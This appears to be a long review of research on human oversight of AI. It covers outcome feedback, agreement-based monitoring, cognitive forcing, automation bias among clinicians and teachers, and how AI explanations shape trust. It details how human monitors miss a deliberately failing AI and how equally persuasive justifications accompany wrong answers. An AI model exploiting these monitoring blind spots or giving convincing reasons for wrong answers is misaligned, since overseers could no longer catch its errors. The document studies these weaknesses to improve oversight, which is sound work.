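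*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. That meta-analysis had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants found out the right answers, and those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons between a team and its better member.

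The team measured synergy as how much better the human-AI pair performed than its better member alone, in standard deviations. Without feedback, synergy was −0.17 (95% credible interval −0.37 to 0.00), so the pair did somewhat worse. With feedback, it was 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). The data were about 2.4 times as probable if feedback made a difference as if it did not, which is weak evidence of an effect.

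The pattern was much stronger in studies where the AI explained its answers. Synergy was −0.31 with explanations alone and 0.30 with explanations and feedback, and the data favoured an effect of feedback by about 21 to 1. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Feedback may let people learn which features of an explanation go with right answers.

These numbers do not show that feedback causes better teamwork, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or go without it. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, run longer sessions or recruit more motivated people. The direction of the results held when Berger, Burton and colleagues added the original meta-analysis's other study characteristics to their models, but this cannot rule out unrecorded differences. Only 24 comparisons combined feedback with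 explanations, and the interval for their synergy (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

The reanalysis could also understate the benefit, because most of the studies reported only average performance over a whole session, which combines the early cases, before participants had learned anything, with the later ones. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants did learn to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. These results and the experiments on doctors suggest that feedback helps when it is prompt and shows clearly whether the AI was right. An experiment that randomised feedback could settle the question fairly cheaply.

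### Comparing the AI's answers with one's own

An overseer who never learns the right answers can still notice how often the AI agrees with them. Take a task with yes-or-no answers, where the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the overseer, working alone, in a share *q*. Suppose for now that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which happens in *qa* of cases, and when both are wrong, because on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are the same answer. So

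agreement = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

When the AI's accuracy changes by one percentage point, its rate of agreement with the overseer changes by 2*q* − 1 points, where *q* is the overseer's own accuracy. An overseer who is always right would see the full change, one who is right 75% of the time would see half of it, and one who is right 55% of the time would see a tenth.

| AI accuracy (*a*) | Agreement if *q* = 75% | Agreement if *q* = 55% | Agreement if *q* = 50% |
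|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 54% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 25% | 45% | 50% |

The overseer in the last column is guessing, and so agrees as often with an excellent system as with one that is always wrong. The overseer who is right 55% of the time is only slightly better able to tell them apart. If the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, this person's agreement with it would fall by nine percentage points, or about one case in eleven.

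With a small sample, an overseer who can only compare an AI's answers with their own may miss even a large drop in its accuracy. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and the overseer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An overseer who sees outcomes needs about a dozen cases. One who can only compare answers, and who already knows the usual level of agreement, needs about 80 cases if their own accuracy is 75%, and roughly 2,200 if it is 55%.

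Another difficulty is that swapping *q* and *a* leaves agreement unchanged, so the overseer cannot tell from a fall in agreement who got worse. If agreement drops from 70% to 55%, the AI's accuracy may have fallen from 90% to 60%, or the overseer's may have fallen from 75% to 56%, perhaps because the overseer is tired or the cases have become harder.

Overseers therefore have to know their own accuracy to work out the AI's from how often they agree with it, and small mistakes about their own accuracy matter. At 70% agreement, an overseer who is right 75% of the time should conclude that the AI is right 90% of the time. If they think their own accuracy is 70%, they will conclude that the AI is always right. If they think it is 85%, they will conclude that the AI is right 79% of the time. People who underestimate their own accuracy will tend to overrate the AI, and overconfident people will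 tend to underrate it, even when they have seen the same answers.

Shared errors can make agreement positively misleading. If *c* is the share of cases in which both are wrong, then on a yes-or-no task

agreement = *q* + *a* − 1 + 2*c*

If the overseer is 75% accurate, an AI is 60% accurate and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% of cases and they agree in 55%. If the AI is instead wrong in every case that the overseer gets wrong, both are wrong in 25% of cases and they agree in 85%. The overseer would then agree more often with this AI than with a 90% accurate one whose errors were independent, and might well trust it more.

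In practice, the overseer and the system are likely to share errors. A faint heart murmur or a blurred scan is hard for both to interpret, and developers often train systems on labels from professionals, so a system can learn the profession's habitual mistakes. Goldman identified the same problem with the guru's followers, except that here one of the two opinions is the overseer's own.

People's own mistakes matter less when a task has many possible answers. If each question has ten options, a person and an AI that are both wrong will seldom pick the same wrong option by chance, so agreement is better evidence that both are right. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine options, someone who is right only half the time would see agreement change by about 44 points for every 100-point change in the AI's accuracy, compared with no change on a yes-or-no task.

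All of this requires the overseer to have their own answer. If they look at the AI's output first and their answer shifts towards it, their agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right.

### A failing AI that few doctors noticed

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether professionals notice a system getting worse. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 resident doctors and 11 experienced ones. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and an AI recommended a classification for each recording. Half the recordings were normal and half abnormal, and participants could replay them as often as they liked.

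The researchers told participants beforehand that the AI had learned from 8,425 recordings and had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its answers by hand, making it right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the final block, they added another warning sign by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording.

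Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first gave their own classification, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Everyone rated their confidence in each classification and rated their trust in the system after every fifth case.

Participants were apparently never told the right answers. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, but its step-by-step description of a trial includes no such feedback. To discover that the AI was failing, they had to compare its answers with their own judgment of the sounds.

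Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unassisted accuracy among those who answered first did not decline significantly, so the recordings had not become harder. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. To end up at 81%, they must have overridden about a tenth of its right answers if they caught none of its errors, and about a fifth if they caught them all. In the other three blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it. Their review therefore failed the stricter standard of success in the first block and the weaker one in the other three.

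The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so participants were right only when they contradicted it. Their accuracy in that block, 58%, is therefore also the share of its wrong answers they overrode.

In answer to an open question afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked explicitly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed reduced reliability. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.40 to 3.03, which is still neutral, even though the system had just been wrong ten times in a row.

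The agreement formula explains some of this. A participant who was right 75% of the time would expect to agree with the AI in about seven of the first ten cases, five or six of the next ten, and five of the ten after that. A drop of two cases in ten could easily be chance. In the last block, the same person would agree with the AI only two or three times, which they could not reasonably blame on their own mistakes. To agree so rarely with a system that was 96% accurate, they would have to be right about 23% of the time, which is much worse than guessing.

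Yet participants seem to have doubted themselves first. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, confidence in that first answer had fallen significantly by the third block, although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgment when they and the AI disagreed. This fits the symmetry of the formula, because a disagreement shows that either the person or the AI is wrong, and people who have just read that the AI is 96% accurate have a reason to think it is them. Similarly, Cau and Spano (2025), reviewing earlier experiments in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, report that people usually follow an AI more when they have seen a high accuracy figure for it,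 though one study of loan decisions found no such effect.

Over a third of the participants were students, although neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the results. They worked on a single task in a quiet room, without a patient or other clinical information such as vital signs. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice might have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the AI's total failure coincided with the mismatched pictures, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Schlicker and colleagues expect real malfunctions to be subtler, and fatigue and time pressure to make them harder to catch. If so, the 58% catch rate may be too optimistic for a hospital. But a real doctor would sometimes learn from an echocardiogram or a colleague that the AI had been wrong, and these participants could not.

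### Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation

Requiring people to record their own answer first is the most common form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they accept an output. This gives the overseer an independent answer to compare with the AI's and should make them less likely to accept a wrong recommendation without thinking.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) popularized the idea with an experiment. The analysis covered 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it, each from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they had to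 click a button to see the suggestion, or they waited 30 seconds for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. People in the forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But 49% of people with no AI found the right ingredient on the same meals.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People identified the right ingredient in 56% of answers without forcing and 57% with it. Since forcing helped them do much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. In the terms used for the pharmacist, forcing raised both the catch rate and the false-override rate, and the two effects cancelled out. Forcing would still be worthwhile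 where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Among the doctors and students listening to heart sounds, forcing people to answer first did not bring even this benefit. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the published figures give a 95% interval for this 13-point gap of about −2 to 27 percentage points. That is too uncertain to show that forcing does harm, but it makes a substantial benefit in that block unlikely.

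One reason for the failure is that answering before seeing the AI's assessment protects only that first answer from the AI's errors. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judge whether each defendant's probability of guilt was low, medium or high. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But after the first group saw the assessment and could revise their answers, only 43% were right. This was not significantly different from the other group's 34% at the equivalent step.

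Most of the people who abandoned a right answer did not adopt the AI's wrong one. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on "medium". They seem to have treated the disagreement as a reason for doubt and chosen a middle answer. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of those who saw the AI's answer first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the human should still judge first, but that another person should then examine any disagreement.

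Participants in the heart-sound experiment could make no such compromise, because they had to choose "normal" or "abnormal". In the last block, anyone who switched from their own answer to the AI's replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those who answered first were, on average, more accurate before they saw the recommendation than after it. Being forced to answer first gave them an independent judgment to compare with the AI's, but some then switched to the AI's answer.

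The tasks also differed in how easily people could see who was right. In the 2021 meal experiment, the AI's mistakes came from overlooking an ingredient that was visible in the photograph, so a second look could resolve the disagreement. Replaying a heart sound may only have reminded participants how unsure they were. Only the heart-sound experiment told participants that its AI was 96% accurate. The comparison group in the meal experiment could accept a suggestion at a glance, whereas both groups in the heart-sound experiment had to listen to the recording before deciding, which already took some thought. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

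Other trials had mixed results. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested a different kind of forcing by showing people only part of an explanation and letting them work out the rest. This reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in two studies, one of 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and one of 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. People can check both kinds of answer fairly easily, but they can't tell from a psychiatric patient's file whether that patient will become violent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging that risk, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

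This pattern suggests that forcing works when people have a good way to resolve the disagreements they notice. The evidence is indirect, since it compares different studies with different participants. Cau and Spano also report a warning from the literature that some of the accuracy gains from answering first may arise because people agree with the AI more, including when it is wrong.

Even when the recorded first answers don't improve the decision at hand, an organisation can store them and calculate how often they agree with the system across hundreds of cases and many reviewers, a larger sample than any one doctor sees. This requires a rule that people answer first, because otherwise there would be no independent answers to store.

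### Users who have no answer of their own

A patient taking a pharmacist's advice, or a client taking a lawyer's, often cannot produce an answer worth comparing with anyone else's, like the overseer in the last column of the agreement table. But they may see one adviser correct another. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what people learn from such corrections. It uses the term "epistemic dependence" for the user's need to rely on knowledge they cannot check.

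In an online simulation, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. Sometimes the planning went smoothly. In other versions, the adviser missed that a course was invalid. Either the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, or an AI assistant found it, when the adviser consulted the assistant or through automatic monitoring. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check it.

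Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though the mistake was corrected. When no AI was involved, their average trust rating fell from 85 to 64 out of 100. When the adviser consulted an AI that found the mistake, the rating fell from 83 to 67. Participants also became less willing to use the same adviser again. But they did not trust the AI assistant significantly more when it had caught a mistake than when there was no mistake to catch. Whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI stepped in automatically also made no significant difference.

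Kim, Daneshi and colleagues interpret this as an asymmetry in which the correction reveals the human's fallibility, but people give the machine no credit for it. Participants may have regarded the AI as a routine rule-checker, or held the adviser responsible because the adviser was the one they dealt with. The researchers did not ask participants directly about responsibility. The study was also too small to rule out modest effects of the AI's role, and its AI never made a mistake, so it cannot show how people would react to a false correction.

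The participants weren't obviously wrong to withhold credit. The adviser's failure to spot an invalid course was direct evidence of a lapse. The AI had succeeded only once, and by the exact version of the 3/*n* calculation, one correct result is compatible with an error rate of up to 95%. A user who saw the AI catch 60 mistakes with no false alarms would have much better reason to trust it. But the user would need the adviser or someone else to check the AI's corrections to recognise a false alarm.

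## How the overseer's expertise changes reliance

Unlike the students in the course-planning experiment, professionals usually have an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Organisations count on this when they put a pharmacist in charge of a dosing system, expecting the pharmacist to notice its errors. This works only if the pharmacist can tell right doses from wrong ones without help, keeps using that ability after the AI has proposed a dose, and overrides the proposal when they judge it wrong. Experiments have found professionals failing at each of these steps.

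### Telling right from wrong without the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. On average, the combination beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but it fell short of whichever of the human or AI did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

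When people were better than the AI at the task to begin with, the combination outperformed either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People who classified photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below what they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI, though they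 did not test this explanation.

The type of participant made no significant difference, although the experiments included doctors, students and online workers. Expertise can still matter, but this result suggests that a professional title helps only if the person who holds it is better at the task than the system they oversee.

A simple calculation shows how quickly that advantage can disappear. On a yes-or-no task where the overseer's errors are independent of the AI's, the overseer is right in this share of their disagreements:

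*q*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *q*)]

where *q* is the overseer's unaided accuracy and *a* is the AI's accuracy. A pharmacist who is right 85% of the time is right in 65% of disagreements with a 75% accurate system. If the vendor replaces it with a 95% accurate one, the same pharmacist, no less skilled than before, is right in only 23% of disagreements.

Since 2023, AI has overtaken professionals on more tasks, so more overseers now work under conditions in which people, on average, made the AI's results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that predicts doctors are likely to worsen the work of AI systems that outperform them when they review it. Its four authors, including the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, cite a comparison on complex real cases in which OpenAI's o3 model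 put the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time. Twenty specialists in internal medicine, working on most of the same cases, did so 15.9% of the time. Two of the essay's authors have financial interests in medical AI, and most of the evidence it cites comes from simulated cases.

Some trial evidence is consistent with this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors gained little from access to GPT-4. Those who could consult it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

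The pooled results may be too gloomy about overseers in real jobs. Few of the experiments gave participants outcome feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their reanalysis, also cites an argument by Hullman and others that some such experiments give participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to identify the right answer. In a real job, a pharmacist with the patient's chart may know something the system does not, such as that a nurse drew the blood sample late. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that people may be worth keeping in high-stakes work if they prevent rare but very damaging errors.

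Professionals may also lose skill while they use the AI. Sánchez describes a study that tracked how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study only compared the periods before and after, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But if the doctors' skill did decline, an organisation cannot assume that its overseers will stay as capable as they were when it installed the system.

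### Judging a case after seeing the AI's answer

Professionals may get a case wrong after seeing a wrong answer, even if they would have got it right alone. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

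| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, without rejecting more of the right ones. Yet even they gave the wrong rating on more than half the mammograms where the AI was wrong. All the radiologists read with AI suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many of these mammograms they would have misread without them. The groups were also small, and Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm from AI advice comes mainly from small or non-randomised studies such as this one.

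A wrong suggestion can also affect where a radiologist looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated less often and for less time in these cases, which gave them less chance to apply their expertise.

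These experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but provide little evidence of how often that happens in a clinic. A system that is usually right can do a lot of good even if radiologists miss most of its mistakes. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, also described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists.

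In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. Each person judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with predictions from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

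The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, the expert moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Those 38 are 7% of all the aided judgments, but they must be a larger share of the cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where the AI was right.

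The experts' average error was about 12 percentage points with the AI, compared with 14 without it, but the changes across the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. A laboratory's conclusion about whether the AI helped would therefore depend on which measure it used. Some of the changes across the line may have had nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 27% two weeks later.

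More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its prediction) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance was 0.51, and it fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The scale measures movement towards the AI's prediction, whether the prediction was good or bad. Participants overall moved towards poor predictions too, though less than towards good ones. The result for experience does not show whether more experienced participants were better at telling good predictions from poor ones or just less willing to change their answers.

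For half the images, participants had only ten seconds. They abandoned a correct judgment equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in 280 each, but under the limit the wrong estimates they ended up with were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. Participants also felt more confident when they had the AI's help, and the more confident they felt, the more they had relied on it. An expert's certainty after reading the AI's answer is therefore poor evidence that they have checked it.

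*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to tell whether people override an AI out of stubbornness or skill. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first took a short course on what counts as effective praise. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right on 16 of the 20 cases in each condition. The table shows the results without AI and with the AI's verdict alone, and omits the conditions with explanations. The false-override rates are calculated from the published averages.

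| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI, all cases | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy without AI, on cases the AI got wrong | 48% | 46% |
| Catch rate with the AI's verdict (*h*) | 34% | 25% |
| False-override rate (*f*) | 21% | 13% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70% | 74% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors, but they also overrode more of its right answers. Both groups had a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.4, so the tutors were no better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They just needed less evidence of an error to override the AI. For both groups *h* was less than twice *f*, well below the fourfold ratio needed with an 80% accurate AI. The gap in accuracy between the groups was not quite statistically significant with the verdict alone, but was significant when averaged over all the conditions.

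The second row of the table shows that people did worse on the cases the AI got wrong than on the others, even without an AI to mislead them. The AI's errors fell largely on cases that people also find hard. An overseer's average accuracy, even a professional's, can therefore overstate how well they will do on the cases the AI gets wrong.

These tutors were 22 years old on average and had professional training, but without the AI they judged praise no better than the online participants did. That may be why the two groups differed only in how readily they overrode the AI. The very experienced radiologists rejected more wrong suggestions without rejecting more right ones, which suggests real skill. But experience did not help the doctors and students who listened to heart sounds in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment.

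Experts may override good advice partly because they distrust machines. The *JAMA* essay cites research on "algorithm aversion", a tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. The essay says this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

### Acting on a disagreement

An overseer can have all the information needed to see that the AI is wrong and still not correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026). Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, and gave the mark they thought it deserved. A list beside the work labelled each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct ones.

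The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the 5. They also randomly varied the student's work so that the 5 was either too harsh (four answers were correct, which deserved an 8) or too lenient (one was correct, which deserved a 2). They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

Teachers corrected an overly harsh suggested mark less when they thought it came from an AI. They ended up 1.58 points away from the fair mark, about 14% further than the 1.38 points when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and usual leniency, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance under the human label.

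When the suggested mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. Teachers were 1.93 points from the fair mark with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label. This estimate is much less precise than the one for harsh marks. The adjusted effect could be anywhere from −0.63 to 0.41, so an equally large effect remains possible. However, the harsh and lenient cases differed significantly when both groups were analyzed together.

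Goulas and colleagues think teachers read harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. The paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders even when the grader was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent.

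Lack of knowledge cannot explain the result, because the correct answers were marked on the page. The experiment can't show whether teachers who kept the AI's harsh mark had counted the correct answers and deferred anyway, or had never counted. The student gets the same mark either way, but the remedies differ. A teacher who didn't count needs a reason to check, whereas one who counted and deferred needs to know that they are allowed to overrule the system and that nobody will blame them for it.

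The label was also not the main source of error. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, their scores were on average well over a point from the score they could have worked out by counting. Some may have had reasons for this, such as giving credit for effort. In comments at the end of the survey, several said that a fair grade has to take account of illness, learning difficulties or a child's situation at home. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, such habits should have been about equally common in both groups, so they cannot easily explain the difference between the groups.

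### Whether knowing about AI helps

An overseer might lack knowledge of AI as well as domain expertise. A doctor who understands how a language model fails might be more careful with its advice, and hospitals have started to train staff on that assumption. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

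The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). They also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76% of cases compared with 91%.

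The 14-point figure is an average over all six cases. If the doctors' scores on the three unaltered cases did not change, their scores on the flawed ones must have fallen by about 28 points.

The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. There was also no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference between the groups may come from good advice helping one group, rather than bad advice leading the other away from diagnoses they would have reached alone.

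Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor may also do worse after hearing a mistaken diagnosis from a respected colleague or reading one in a referral letter. On this view, the trial shows that doctors use the information they are given, which is usually sensible. It is not evidence of a special bias towards machines. To show automation bias, the researchers would have had to give some doctors the same wrong advice and tell them it came from a person.

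Goulas and colleagues made that comparison, though with teachers, and their results partly support the objection. When teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, the remaining error was about four-fifths as large as when they thought an AI had given it, so only about a fifth of the error under the AI label can be attributed to that label. The source of the advice can therefore matter too, although the researchers detected no effect of the label for lenient marks. No group marked the work without a suggested score, so the experiment does not show how much of the error under the human label came from the suggestion itself.

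It matters for training, though not for the patient, whether the doctor was misled by a machine in particular or would have been misled by a wrong answer from anyone. If most of the harm comes from seeing any wrong answer before the doctor forms their own, a course about language models addresses only a small part of the problem, and the doctor also needs ways to test an answer regardless of its source.

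The AI label also affected Greek teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly, widening the gap for harsh marks by 0.49 points. Among the other teachers, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. The effect was also clear among teachers under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees, but not among older teachers or those with only a first degree. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the university's account of the research, presents this as one of the most striking findings. The researchers are more cautious in the paper, because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them may be due to chance. Self-rated technological literacy is also very different from technical expertise.

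*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they receive training in AI. This is consistent with the trial in Pakistan, where doctors who got unaltered advice did well. Training could teach doctors to make better use of good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice, so studies would need to measure the two effects separately.

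The content of a course probably matters as well. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers on the Greek study, told Monash Business School that people need to see specifically how and when their own judgment is likely to go wrong, and that telling them AI can be wrong is not enough. The team is developing a course for teachers based on that principle. To test the course, they would have to assign teachers to it at random and then give them correct marks as well as incorrect ones, because the course might only make teachers more suspicious.

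## What explanations tell an overseer

Often the only evidence an overseer sees on the screen is the AI system's answer and the reasons it gives. People call these reasons explanations, a word that covers three different things.

Suppose the vancomycin system proposes cutting a patient's dose from 1,000 to 750 milligrams. It could show how it produced that number, for example that the kidney measurements influenced it most. It could display an argument that the lower dose is correct because the kidneys are clearing the drug more slowly, so the usual dose would build up in the blood. Or it could point to evidence the pharmacist can check, such as a blood test in the chart showing that kidney function has halved since Monday.

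One sentence can be all three, which makes them easy to confuse. But an account of the process can be true even if the dose is wrong, because a system can use the right measurements badly. An argument can be sound even if the system reached its answer in some other way. And the pharmacist can look up the blood test without knowing anything about the system. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. The supporting text a language model writes describes why its answer is correct, which is not necessarily why the model produced it.

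### The case for explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model computed, and plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats these as separate qualities and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can misdescribe the model's decision process and give users unjustified confidence.

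Developers can estimate what influenced an output by deleting or masking parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. If an AI's proposed drug dose changes a lot without the kidney results and barely changes without the patient's weight, the kidney results mattered more. Developers can also fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one on cases like the one in question. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simple model can never be completely faithful. If it matched the original in every respect, the original would already be understandable and nobody would need the simple model.

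Explanations are supposed to calibrate trust by letting the overseer accept outputs with good reasons and override those with bad ones. For this to work, the explanation has to reflect either the system's process or the evidence for its answer, the overseer has to be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and bad explanations have to accompany wrong outputs more often than right ones.

How much a good explanation should raise the overseer's trust depends on a ratio like the one for second opinions:

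P(explanation seems good | output is right) ÷ P(explanation seems good | output is wrong)

Suppose the pharmacist thinks a dose has an 80% chance of being right. If the system gives good explanations for 90% of its right doses and 30% of its wrong ones, a good explanation raises that chance to about 92%, and a bad one lowers it to about 36%. If it gives good explanations equally often for right and wrong doses, the chance stays at 80%.

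### Reasons that look equally good for right and wrong answers

The experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues comes close to measuring this ratio. They gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

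The researchers generated Theta's explanations by prompting ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct. They did this for the right and the wrong answer to every question, and ChatGPT produced a justification for both. Each explanation therefore justified an assigned answer and did not record how a model had reached it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer.

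| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Overrode wrong answers | Rating of justification, right answers | Rating of justification, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 6.0 | 5.4 |

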